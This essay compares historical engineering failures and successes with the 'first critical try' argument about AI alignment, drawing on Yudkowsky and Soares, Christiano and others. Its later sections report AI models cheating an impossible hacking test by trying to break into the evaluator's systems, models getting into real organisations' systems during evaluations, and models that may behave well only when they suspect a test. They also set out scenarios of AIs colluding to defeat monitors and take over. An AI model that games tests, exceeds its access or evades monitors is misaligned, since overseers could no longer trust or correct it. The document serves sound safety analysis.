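| Apollo 8 | December 1968 | Crew on a Saturn V, and in orbit around the Moon |
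| Apollo 9 | March 1969 | Crew in the lander, in Earth orbit |
| Apollo 10 | May 1969 | Crew in the lander, down to about 15 km above the Moon |
| Apollo 11 | July 1969 | Final descent, landing and take-off |

By the time Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin began their descent, earlier crews had flown every part of the mission except the last 15 km to the surface, the stay there and the take-off. The engine that would lift them off had no backup, but earlier missions had fired the same type of engine in space. Armstrong had practised landing in a jet-powered trainer, and had once ejected moments before it crashed.

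NASA took some steps less gradually than it could have. It flew all three stages of the Saturn V together on the rocket's first flight, instead of testing them one at a time, and the flight succeeded. On the second flight, Apollo 6, the rocket shook violently, two engines shut down early and another would not restart. Engineers found that a thin fuel line had probably vibrated until it broke. Ground tests had missed the problem because air condensing on the cold line had damped the vibration. The engineers reproduced the failure in a vacuum chamber and redesigned the line, and the next Saturn V carried a crew. Like the team behind Mars Observer, they had relied on tests that differed from space in an important way. But Apollo 6 carried no crew, and the data it sent back let them find and correct the fault.

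The programme cost about $25 billion at the time. On 27 January 1967 a fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee in the Apollo 1 spacecraft during a rehearsal on the launch pad, according to Live Science's *How many people have died in space?* The cabin was full of pure oxygen, and the pressure inside held the inward-opening hatch shut. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel. Afterwards engineers fitted a hatch that opened outwards, removed much of the flammable material and stopped using pure oxygen in the cabin on the launch pad. Four other astronauts died in training jet crashes between 1964 and 1967.

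Shea's team turned out to be much too pessimistic about flights to the Moon. Nine Apollo crews went there and all returned, six of them after landing. If NASA had stood to lose ten crews for each one that returned, nine safe returns in a row would have been practically impossible. Jones writes that both the fire and the forecasts seriously alarmed Apollo's engineers, which may have helped them prove the forecasts wrong. But at 95% confidence, nine safe returns are compatible with up to a 28% chance of losing the crew on each flight, so they don't show that the flights were safe. Apollo 13's crew nearly died in 1970, when an oxygen tank exploded on the way to the Moon.

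People also choose Apollo as an example with hindsight, knowing that it succeeded. The Soviet Union was trying to put a person on the Moon in the same years. It never fired the complete first stage of its N1 Moon rocket on the ground, and all four N1 launches failed between 1969 and 1972.

For Armstrong and Aldrin, Apollo 11 was a first critical try, because nobody could have rescued them if their engine had not lit. NASA, however, was already preparing Apollo 12 and could have tried again, as it had after the fire. The landing shows that a first attempt can succeed when engineers have rehearsed nearly all of it under real conditions. They could rehearse so much because crews could turn back at most steps. Apollo 10's crew took a lander to within 15 km of the Moon, found that their radar and engines worked, and flew home.

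## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the main failures with two successes, Chicago Pile-1 and the Apollo flights to the Moon. "First damage" is the first injury, death or broken equipment from the same cause, whether or not anyone recognised it at the time. "Control" is when that cause stopped doing harm or a fix was in place.

| Case | Physics known beforehand | Forecast | Outcome | Warnings on record | Years from first damage to control | Time to stop or repair it |
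|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | No | None | Early British radiologists' cancer deaths 75% above other doctors' | Burns, 1896; shielding advice, 1901 | 58 | None once exposed |
| Radium paint | Partly | No hazard (company's expert) | Bone cancer in 2.7% of people measured | Chemist's report, 1923 | 3 | None once swallowed |
| Chicago Pile-1 | Yes | Slow growth | Slow growth | None | No damage | Minutes |
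| Bomb cores stacked by hand | Yes | None | Two fatal accidents in nine months | Fermi's reported remark | Under 1 | None |
| Castle Bravo | Mostly | About 6 megatons | 15 megatons | None known | 9 (to the 1963 ban on tests in the air) | None |
| Apollo Moon flights | Yes | Ten crews lost for each one returned | Nine crews, all returned | Fire, 1967 | Under 2 | Ample at most steps |
| Three Mile Island | Yes | One core melt per 20,000 reactor-years | One per 6,700 (world record so far) | Valves stuck at other plants | Unclear | Hours |
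| Chernobyl | Yes | Shutdown lowers power | Shutdown probably raised it | 1975 and 1983 | 11 or more | Seconds |
| *Challenger* | Mostly | One shuttle lost per 100,000 flights | One per 68 | From 1977 to the night before launch | 7 | None |
| *Columbia* | Partly | 1% chance of losing ramp foam | About 10% | Foam losses from 1983 | 25 | Days, by a risky rescue |
| Fukushima | Yes | 3-metre wave | 14 to 15 metres | 2002 and 2008 | 2 (to new rules) | Hours to days |
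| Mars probes | Yes | None | 25 of 47 failed | Various | About 40 | Only by radio |

Ignorance of basic physics explains only the oldest failures. For Castle Bravo and for *Columbia*, a single experiment could have supplied the missing knowledge. In most of the other failures, as in the two successes, specialists already knew the relevant science, so that knowledge was not enough to prevent failure.

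Most of the forecasts were too optimistic. The Reactor Safety Study calculated its figure from the failure rates of parts and underestimated the risk by a factor of about three, though three core melts are too few to establish the true rate. Shuttle managers started from how safe the shuttle ought to be and underestimated the risk by a factor of about 1,500. Apollo's forecasters, by contrast, greatly overestimated the risk.

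Someone had given a warning in almost every case, but managers also need a way to pick out the few warnings that matter. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that the shuttle had just over 4,000 parts in its most critical classes, and that at any time NASA had more than 3,000 waivers that let it fly with unresolved problems. If some other part had failed, investigators would probably have found a warning about that part too. For the O-rings, the worsening damage should have been enough to show managers that the warning mattered.

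Damage that killed nobody rarely led to a fix. Foam had been coming off the shuttle's tank for about 22 years before *Columbia* was lost, and the O-rings had been eroding for four years before *Challenger*. NASA flew a redesigned part within about three years of each disaster. Soviet engineers likewise left the RBMK's control rods unchanged after the Leningrad accident and changed them only after Chernobyl. Controls on X-rays came more slowly, even after people had died, because the cancers took decades to appear.

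Once a failure had begun, people could seldom save the machine or the victims. The operators at Three Mile Island and Fukushima had hours or days to act, but misleading or dead instruments kept them from using the time well. In every case, though, people who could change the next machine survived.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known general theory of such failures after studying Three Mile Island. *Normal Accidents* applies the theory to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one is complex, while an assembly line is not. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly affects the next, with little slack and few substitutes. A dam is tightly coupled but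 simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find another teacher when one is absent.

When a system has both properties, small failures that would be harmless separately can combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare. People who run such a system also face a dilemma, because fast processes require central control but confusing ones require decisions by the people closest to them. Perrow concluded that if a system of this kind could kill hundreds of people at once, society should abandon, shrink or redesign it.

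Adding safety devices may not help, because each one creates new ways for parts to interact. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Dulac and colleagues take this example from the theory's supporters, but they think Perrow's conclusion is too pessimistic because he considers only one remedy, adding backups. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the connections between its parts. They can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. The narrow vessels in uranium plants support this objection, since they made accidents much less likely without extra alarms or valves.

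### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control, a power grid and US Navy aircraft carriers because they seemed to do dangerous work with very few failures. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how carrier crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck, although nearly the whole crew changes about every 40 months. The paper attributes their reliability to constant training, experienced petty officers who move from ship to ship, and a rule that even the most junior person on the flight deck must halt operations on seeing certain dangers, with no punishment for a false alarm. By contrast, the engineers who wanted to delay *Challenger* or photograph *Columbia* had to prove their case first.

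The Navy reached this standard by learning from accidents. Rochlin and colleagues call its written guidelines "the book of historical errors", and report that each new ship's crew still has to learn by trial and error how to park aircraft on its deck. When the Navy cut one carrier's training by two weeks to save money, the risks visibly rose. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that 776 US naval aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015, though part of that fall reflects a smaller fleet.

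Dulac and colleagues object that these organisations do not test Perrow's theory, because their work is neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. The Berkeley group itself wrote that people in such organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which was never true of the shuttle. *Organizing for Reliability* later acknowledged that the units the group studied did not necessarily represent their whole organisations.

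Rochlin and colleagues, however, regarded a carrier's flight deck as tightly coupled, since events there can move too fast for anyone to consult a superior. Neither side can measure coupling in a way that would settle the disagreement, so it is easy to call a system loosely coupled because it has a good safety record. The research still shows that discipline can keep a familiar operation safe, but it is much weaker evidence about a new one, because the carrier crews had decades of earlier mistakes to learn from.

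### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the accidents and near misses of American nuclear forces. He found many previously unknown near-accidents, even though the forces had money, strict discipline and an overwhelming reason to avoid mistakes, advantages that should have favoured high-reliability theory. In a conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, he attributes the danger to three conditions: extra safety devices create hidden ways for several things to fail together, failures spread quickly, and people protect their own organisation's interests instead of learning from mistakes.

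A communications failure in November 1961 shows how backups can fail together. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, lost contact with the air-defence headquarters and with the radar station at Thule in Greenland that would have detected a Soviet attack. Losing several supposedly independent lines at once looked like the start of a war, so bomber crews across the country started their engines. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, all the lines between the two headquarters ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

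A B-52 flying near Thule radioed the station and reported that there had been no attack. The extra precaution had worked, but in January 1968 a B-52 monitoring the same station crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium, though there was no nuclear explosion.

Other near misses came from people doing their own jobs properly. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) recounts one from Sagan's book. At the start of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, an Atlas missile was ready for a test launch at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The base armed its other missiles with nuclear warheads, then fired the test missile on schedule, although the Soviet Union could have taken it for an attack. In 2007 an American crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from one base to another.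 The American Scholar's *On the Brink* says nobody had checked the missiles because everyone assumed someone else would.

Perrow reports that Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. But none of these incidents led to an accidental nuclear explosion or a war, and a near miss can support either theory, since something went wrong and something else stopped it. Sagan recognised this. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan's judgement that the forces did worse than people knew at the time, but better than they should have expected. His evidence is strong against the claim that good organisation makes serious failures negligible, but gives much weaker support to the claim that a catastrophe is inevitable.

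### Which cases fit which theory

Three Mile Island is Perrow's model case. By his account, the accident took four failures, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them by itself. Viking 1 fits too, because either the dead receiver or the bad software change by itself would probably not have ended the mission. So does Mars Polar Lander, whose legs and software probably both worked as designed.

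The worst reactor and shuttle accidents fit Perrow's theory less well, and he excluded most of them himself. He wrote that large mistakes by designers, managers and workers had caused *Challenger* and Chernobyl, and that both were "clearly avoidable". The abstract of his *Fukushima and the Inevitability of Accidents* (2011) treated Fukushima as the sort of disaster his theory predicts. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), after TEPCO had admitted ignoring warnings, he instead blamed bad management, which complexity and coupling had made worse. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Fukushima* (2011) argued that nuclear catastrophes are inevitable because designers cannot imagine every way a complex system might fail. That may be true in general, but TEPCO's engineers had calculated a wave of about the right height three years before the accident.

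In 1984 Perrow predicted a major nuclear disaster within ten years, and Chernobyl exploded two years later. By his own later classification, though, Chernobyl was not the kind of accident his theory describes. The theory is also hard to refute, because Perrow reserves the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tried hard to be safe, and investigators nearly always find someone who did not. Even Three Mile Island may not qualify, because he thought its managers had not tried very hard, and three of the four failures had happened before.

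Fukushima was probably a case of neglecting a known danger that TEPCO could have guarded against cheaply. The radium companies' conduct after 1923 is a clearer example of such neglect. *Challenger* is harder to classify, because managers overrode a specific warning, but only after years of what Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. Better discipline might have prevented all three, as high-reliability researchers would expect.

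Neither theory explains much about X-rays, the first years of radium or the lithium in the Bravo bomb. The people involved lacked a fact they needed, and neither a simpler system nor a better-drilled crew would have supplied it. These cases are the closest to true first attempts, so the two theories are least useful for the cases that matter most to the argument from past accidents.

### Disasters that did not happen

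People remember most of the cases in the table because they went wrong. Perrow points out that investigators who find two bad conditions at a wrecked plant tend to blame both, but nobody looks for plants with the same two conditions that never had an accident. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because the wind, the warning time or the number of people nearby was different, so a list of famous disasters would leave them all out.

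This problem does not affect every figure. Slingshot's list of maiden rocket flights and the counts of Mars missions and reactor-years include the successes, so nobody chose those cases for their outcomes. The problem is more serious when someone uses a handful of well-known technologies to argue that people usually fail at the first attempt. A fair list would also include dangerous technologies that became safe and feared ones that never did much harm.

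Commercial aviation became safe, though not at the first attempt. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) starts its count in 1958 and shows the highest yearly accident rates in the early years of jet travel, when there were few flights. The count leaves out the first years of the Comet, the first jet airliner, including 1954, when two Comets broke up in the air because metal fatigue had cracked their cabins.

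| Airliners counted | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|
| First-generation jets, last available ten-year average | 2.45 |
| Second-generation jets, last available ten-year average | 1.11 |
| All jets, 2005 | 0.39 |
| All jets, 2025 | 0.09 |
| Newest generation of jets, ten years to 2025 | 0.04 |

The figure for 2025 is based on three accidents. It excludes the year's worst accident, an Air India crash that killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Including it would raise the rate to 0.11. The airlines' trade association, which also counts turboprops, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021 to 2025 (IATA, 2026). The space shuttle's rate was about 80,000 times IATA's figure.

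Airlines and manufacturers had many accidents to learn from. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 645 fatal accidents since 1959, which killed nearly 32,000 people. Only 31 were in the last ten years, although those years had more than a quarter of all flights. Engineers could study each wreck and change thousands of similar aircraft. They also came to design for the accidents they expected. Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large* compares NASA's approach to debris with designing airliners as if birds would never hit them.

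New designs can still fail early. In 2018 and 2019, two of Boeing's new 737 MAX jets crashed, partly because software pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. Aviation therefore shows that people can greatly reduce a failure rate when each failure kills at most a few hundred people, but it is poor evidence that they could have done so without the failures.

The hazards people feared from recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, never materialised. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, and planned to put the result into live bacteria. According to *The Asilomar Conference*, Berg dropped the plan after hearing concerns from another scientist, Bob Pollack, and discussing the dangers with colleagues. Berg recalled in *Asilomar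 and recombinant DNA* (2004) that people feared new plagues, lasting damage to the environment and changes to human evolution.

In July 1974 Berg and other scientists publicly asked researchers to suspend such work until they could assess the risk. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone complied. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for containing the organisms, with the strictest precautions for the experiments that seemed most dangerous. Research resumed, and nobody has traced an epidemic to it in the half century since.

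The precautions may have prevented a disaster, or there may never have been much danger. The second explanation seems more likely for ordinary experiments, because regulators relaxed the rules within a few years and researchers then did vast numbers of these experiments without the feared results. Perrow's chart of risky systems places genetic engineering among the complex and tightly coupled ones, along with nuclear plants and aircraft, so his theory gave no reason to expect it to be safer than the others. The pause was a small sacrifice compared with the harm people feared, and nobody could have known beforehand whether it was necessary.

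### Failures that leave nobody to count them

Remembering mainly disasters makes technology look more dangerous than it is, but the very worst risks look smaller than they are because an accident that killed everyone would leave no record.

Suppose that people on each of 1,000 planets use a technology that has a 10% chance every year of killing them all. After 40 years, about 15 planets still have inhabitants, since 0.9^40 is about 1.5%. Historians on all 15 find a perfect safety record. Using the rule of three, they conclude with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 3/40, or 7.5%, when it is actually 10%. If the failures left witnesses, the rule would mislead few people, because those on the other 985 planets would know about the danger.

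Philosophers disagree about how much survivors can infer about a risk from their own survival. Some argue that people could never have observed their own extinction, so they can learn nothing about the risk from having survived. Others argue that survival is still evidence of safety, because people on a dangerous planet would probably have died. Similarly, someone who survives a firing squad has reason to suspect that the guns were not loaded. On either view, survivors can learn more from smaller accidents and near misses, which leave witnesses. The American nuclear near misses are therefore better evidence about the risk of accidental war than the fact that no such war has happened.

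## Whether the cases tell us anything about AI

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so anyone who wants a base rate for controlling one has to estimate it from other technologies. Yudkowsky and Soares do this in *A Cursed Problem*, the tenth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare alignment, the task of giving an AI goals its makers would want it to have, with launching space probes and running nuclear reactors. They think alignment is harder than either, but they expect people could solve it by trial and error, as happened with flight, if humanity could survive the errors.

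### Engineers who knew more and still failed

Mars Observer's builders had lessons from earlier probes, ground tests, exact physical laws and years to think about what might go wrong, and they still lost the spacecraft. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers have far less to work with. They create a modern AI model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, sometimes trillions, until the model performs well in training, rather than by writing it line by line. Nobody can yet reliably read the model's goals from those numbers. Yudkowsky compares the developers to medieval alchemists, who had plenty of observations and working recipes but could not predict which new recipe would work, and, more politely, to metallurgists before the 20th century.

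Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, points out in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that physicists know the exact multiplication factor above which a chain reaction grows out of control, but nobody knows how capable an AI must be before it becomes immensely dangerous.

Yudkowsky also ranks AI companies below the engineers behind Chernobyl. He writes that the Soviet engineers had an actual theory of why the reactor should not explode, written down for others to read, and that the control room had real handbooks. The complaint that AI companies lack handbooks no longer holds, at least for the largest companies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its safety practices meet Californian and European rules. It accompanies an older framework for the most serious risks.

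The complaint about theory is stronger. The theory behind the Chernobyl reactor was wrong about what would happen if the core lost its water, and the reactor's handbook contained no warning that the shutdown button could add power. But because the designers had made a definite prediction, physicists could see from 1973 onwards that their measurements contradicted it. AI developers seldom have a comparable prediction to check a surprising result against.

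An online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same point with a success, Chicago Pile-1. The pile had no containment building, no inspectors and no thick rulebook, and it stayed under control because Fermi understood the reaction. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that he could have been wrong, and that an unknown effect might have left part of Chicago uninhabitable. They slightly understate his precautions, such as the emergency rods and the squad with cadmium solution. But those precautions also depended on understanding the reaction, because otherwise nobody would have known to use cadmium or when to stop.

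The borrowed failure rates may be too low for AI, because engineers choose what to attempt. The record of space probes covers only projects that engineers already had good reason to think possible. Yudkowsky imagines asking an aerospace engineer to make a contagious virus that stops people ageing. The engineer would refuse, because careful checking doesn't help when nobody knows what a working design would look like. People disagree about whether superintelligence is more like the virus or the probe, but if it is more like the virus, the roughly 50% failure rate of Mars missions is too optimistic an estimate for it.

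### Why a safe test may mislead

Developers can test an AI safely only while it is too weak to kill everyone or to stop them from changing its goals. Every alignment method has to work on the first try once the AI is strong enough to do either. In a passage that Adler quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap between these two periods the central difficulty of alignment.

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, another supplement to the book, imagines testing whether a colleague called Bob would make a safe dictator by letting him play dictator of a town. The test is poor because Bob has no army to misuse and knows that the townspeople can still throw him out. Developers could try to improve the test by tricking a weak AI into believing it had a chance to seize power, then training it not to take it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the training would apply to an AI gullible enough to fall for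 the trick, while the dangerous one would see real opportunities and understand them in detail. Developers could also study the weak AI's internal workings, but they would need a theory of how those workings change as the AI gets smarter or builds smarter successors. They could not test that theory beforehand either.

The supplement gives Newton's laws as an example of a theory that passed a vast number of tests but fails in new conditions. The few signs that the laws would fail near the speed of light were minor, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. A regulator who banned an interstellar flight because of that drift would have been right, even though the ban would have seemed absurd.

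Experience can mislead people too. From 1929 France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that would have worked very well in the First World War. French commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, long enough for them to move troops there. In May 1940 the Germans came through quickly enough to defeat France, which had no chance to build a better line. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that Germany also had only one chance, and won. Having only one chance therefore doesn't by itself make failure likely, even though it makes failure more serious.

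A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* makes the related objection that results from tests in a safe situation may still hold in the dangerous one, because the two "might be similar in the relevant respects". For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia, although the two places differ in countless ways. The comment argues that Yudkowsky therefore needs to say which differences matter and why.

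Tests predicted real performance in only some of the historical cases. Ground tests misled the engineers of Mars Observer and Apollo 6 because weightlessness and vacuum changed how the parts behaved. Fermi's measurements on a half-built pile did apply to the finished one, because he knew which differences mattered. With AI, the most worrying difference between testing and real use is that a system may recognise a real chance to take over and behave badly only then.

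### Learning from weaker systems

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup, and that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he says Yudkowsky often conflates this second claim with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures.

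Christiano thinks researchers can learn a lot by producing and studying small versions of alignment failures, and by setting standards for understanding a model's internal workings and trying to meet them. He thinks developers will probably keep training AIs as their abilities grow, so their methods won't have to work across one large jump in ability. AIs that speed up research in general should also speed up research on alignment.

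The argument is partly about deception. Yudkowsky has argued that an AI which pretends to be aligned would hide other problems until it was too late. Christiano replies that researchers can study the pretence itself in advance. He argues that solving it would let them see and work on the other problems, and that they lose regardless of those problems if they can't solve it.

Christiano worries more about institutions. People usually fix a technology because they see it fail, but a company can sell a useful AI without solving alignment, so nothing forces it to solve alignment in time. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder and has a much smaller effect on the scientific one. The shuttle is a good precedent for his worry, since NASA kept flying with damaged O-rings even though some of its own engineers knew what was wrong.

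Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, took a similar view in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. Marks wrote that at each level of AI capability there is some probability of a catastrophe from which people could not recover, and that earlier work with weaker AIs can change that probability substantially. This work includes researching how to align and control the weaker AIs, strengthening the world's defences, and getting as much useful labour as possible from those AIs. How much it helps depends on how long people have, how well they use the time, and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones.

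Yudkowsky denies saying that people could learn nothing. He writes that Mars Observer might have failed even sooner without earlier probes, but that its builders still "had not learned enough" to get it to Mars. He also thinks it doesn't help that many mistakes along the way are harmless. For example, the founders of a shoe company can make many attempts at a good shoe, but they usually get only one attempt at building the company.

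The two sides therefore disagree about how well lessons from weak AIs carry over to strong ones. Marks says this too, and adds that the essay does not help to settle the question. Past accidents cannot settle it either, because none of them measures how well those lessons carry over.

In an online debate, Yudkowsky described a hypothetical case in which two dozen things change once AIs can kill everyone. Developers have already met 12 of these changes in a milder form and have imagined and tested for another six, which leaves six surprises. Yudkowsky says that if the surprises cause one-third of the developers' solutions to fail, everyone dies.

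That conclusion depends on how many of the solutions must work and whether they can fail together. Suppose there are six, and each independently has a two-thirds chance of surviving. If all six must work, the chance of success is (2/3)^6, or about 9%. If any one is enough, as when each of six monitors can shut the AI down alone, the chance is 1 − (1/3)^6, or 99.9%. But the monitors may share a weakness, like two emergency pumps in the same basement. If there is a 20% chance that one trick defeats them all, the chance of success falls to about 80%, and a seventh monitor with the same weakness would hardly raise it.

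### Whether there has to be a critical try

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a critical try is worrying only if failure is fairly likely and people cannot learn enough in safer conditions to make it unlikely. He notes that people sometimes get hard things right the first time, such as the Moon landing. They usually do this by practising where the stakes are lower and conditions are similar enough, as the Apollo crews did.

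Carlsmith also asks whether a critical try has to happen. He defines it by the moment when AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower everyone. People could survive an AI with bad goals until then, but afterwards they depend on the AI not wanting to use that ability. AIs could gain this advantage in several ways, some easier to prevent than others.

| Who could take over | How people might prevent it | Carlsmith's view |
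|---|---|---|
| One AI by itself | Keep power spread out and defences strong | Possible, and worth working towards |
| Several AIs working together | Rely less on AIs to guard other AIs, and keep them from coordinating | Harder |
| Many AIs acting separately within a short time | Blocking coordination is not enough | Harder still |
| Many AIs acting separately over a long time | Notice and correct each case before the next | Easier than over a short time |

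The first two rows are in tension. The best defence against a superintelligent hacker may be another superintelligence, so a world in which no single AI could take over may be one in which several could do it together. Yudkowsky expects that superintelligences would do so, by striking a bargain that left humans out. He adds that any scheme in which AIs police one another would have to work the first time. Adler feels that it should be possible to make things safer with some scheme of this kind, but he would not want to bet on one at such high stakes.

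Even a badly aligned and very capable AI might not produce a critical failure. An AI that games its tests or makes strange mistakes can do serious damage and still leave people able to fix it. An unrecoverable failure requires an AI that would try to take control, and nobody knows how often failed alignment would produce such an AI.

### Surviving several critical steps

If people survive the first AI that could have killed them, they will probably build a stronger one, which is another critical try. Let p₁ be the chance of catastrophe at the first step, p₂ the chance at the second if the first went well, and so on. The chance of surviving n steps is

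(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The result depends much more on whether the risk falls than on where it starts.

| Risk at each step | Chance of surviving 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 1% every time | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 10%, then a half of that, a third, a quarter and so on | 90% | 74% | 59% |
| 10%, halving every time | 90% | 81% | 81% |

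With any fixed risk, however small, the chance of survival shrinks towards zero as the steps continue. If the risk halves at each step, the chance never drops below 81%, and nearly all the danger comes in the first few steps. In the third row, the risk keeps falling, but so slowly that the chance of survival drops to 47% after 1,000 steps and eventually approaches zero. People have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if all the future risks add up to a finite total.

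The risk could also rise if AIs become more capable faster than people learn to control them. If it starts at 1% and doubles with each step, the chance of survival is 72% after five steps and 18% after seven.

Marks expects a limited number of steps until either a catastrophe happens or people hand the problem over to AIs that can manage it properly. Preparation would then be very valuable, because cutting the risk from 10% to 5% at each of ten steps would raise the chance of survival from 35% to 60%. But the handover is a critical step too. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that the AIs in charge would have to build safe successors, which would have to do the same, perhaps for a very long time.

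Uncertainty about the risk also changes the chance of survival. Suppose someone thinks the risk per step is equally likely to be zero or 20%. The average is 10%, but the chance of surviving ten steps is about 55%, compared with 35% if the risk is known to be 10%. The chance is higher because people survive any number of steps if the risk is zero.

Rockets give a rough idea of how fast a risk can fall. In Slingshot's list, 45% of new rockets failed on their first flights, 27% on their second and 6% on their third. If these were three critical steps in a row, the chance of surviving all three would be about 38%. That estimate is too optimistic for AI, because the rates for second and third flights include companies that lost a rocket, found out why and tried again. Nobody could do that after a critical failure, so the risk would have to fall through tests, theory and near misses alone.

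### Catastrophes that people wrongly predicted

A Guardian review of the book countered this base rate with another, the rate at which predictions of catastrophe have failed. People have confidently made many such predictions. In 1968, for example, the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and they did not.

The record of failed predictions is a fair reason to distrust anyone who is certain of doom, but it is hard to use as a base rate. Every past prediction of human extinction has failed, but nobody would be left to record one that came true. Predictions of smaller disasters have a mixed record. Thiokol's engineers were right about the danger of cold to the O-rings, and TEPCO's were right about the height of the tsunami. Other predicted disasters did not happen, partly because people acted on the warnings. Warnings from specialists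 who can describe a mechanism, as Thiokol's engineers did, probably come true more often than warnings in general, and critics could reasonably ask whether Yudkowsky's warning is of this kind.

A low success rate for such warnings would not be enough to decide what to do, either. If only one in 50 came true, the risk would still be 2%. Adler is not sure that Yudkowsky and Soares are right, but considers even a 1 or 2% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone an outlandish risk to tolerate.

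According to Lawfare's review of the book, the book's thesis depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. Accident rates bear mainly on the first question. They provide almost no evidence on the second, because none of the accidents involved a technology that was trying to defeat people.

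### Machines that may recognise a test

A reactor has the same flaws whether or not anyone is testing it, so a physicist who ran the right test on the RBMK would find the flaw in its control rods. But people have built machines that behave differently under inspection. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test, and that on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. More tests of the same kind would never have exposed the difference. The concern about AI is that a model could come to behave this way without anybody programming it to.

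Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it seems if the model suspects it is being tested, even though it might have behaved just as well without the suspicion. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 tests but suspects a test in 960 of them. By the rule of three, its rate of bad behaviour is below 0.3% if all 1,000 tests are a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere, but the limit rises to 7.5% if only the other 40 are.

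In other respects AI is much easier to test than earlier machines. A developer can copy a model, run it through the same situation thousands of times and change one detail at a time, which NASA could not do with Mars Observer. Developers can also look inside a running model, and restore an earlier version if training goes wrong. Weaker AIs may also help developers check stronger ones, which no reactor could do for its designers. The record of older technologies does not reflect these large advantages. They are most useful for finding mistakes that a model makes whether or not the situation looks like a test.

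### Failures that people could recover from

Nearly all AI failures so far have been recoverable. Britain's AI Security Institute describes a hacking test that was accidentally impossible to solve. A model taking the test tried to cheat by running code on an outside internet service to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage and leaked no information.

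OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed cases in which models got into real organisations' systems during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

Christiano and Marks can fairly cite these cases as support for their view. The AIs misbehaved while they were too weak to do lasting harm, people noticed, and developers could change the next system. But a near miss helps only if people find the cause and fix it. Shuttle flights survived damage to the O-rings and heat shield for years, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable to NASA.

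People also have to notice a failure. AISI built a monitor to find cheating in its tests, but warns that the monitor may have missed some cases, so the counts are a minimum. At Vinča, the detectors had stopped tracking the reactor's power, so the experimenters did not know it was still rising.

OpenAI put a major training run on hold in August 2026, whereas NASA did not stop work after losing foam in October 2002. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes the monitoring OpenAI added. Automatic classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. According to eWeek, the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used during development.

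Many other jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, and it prioritized moving its safety and alignment work. Whether an alert within 30 minutes is soon enough depends on how fast a dangerous AI could act.

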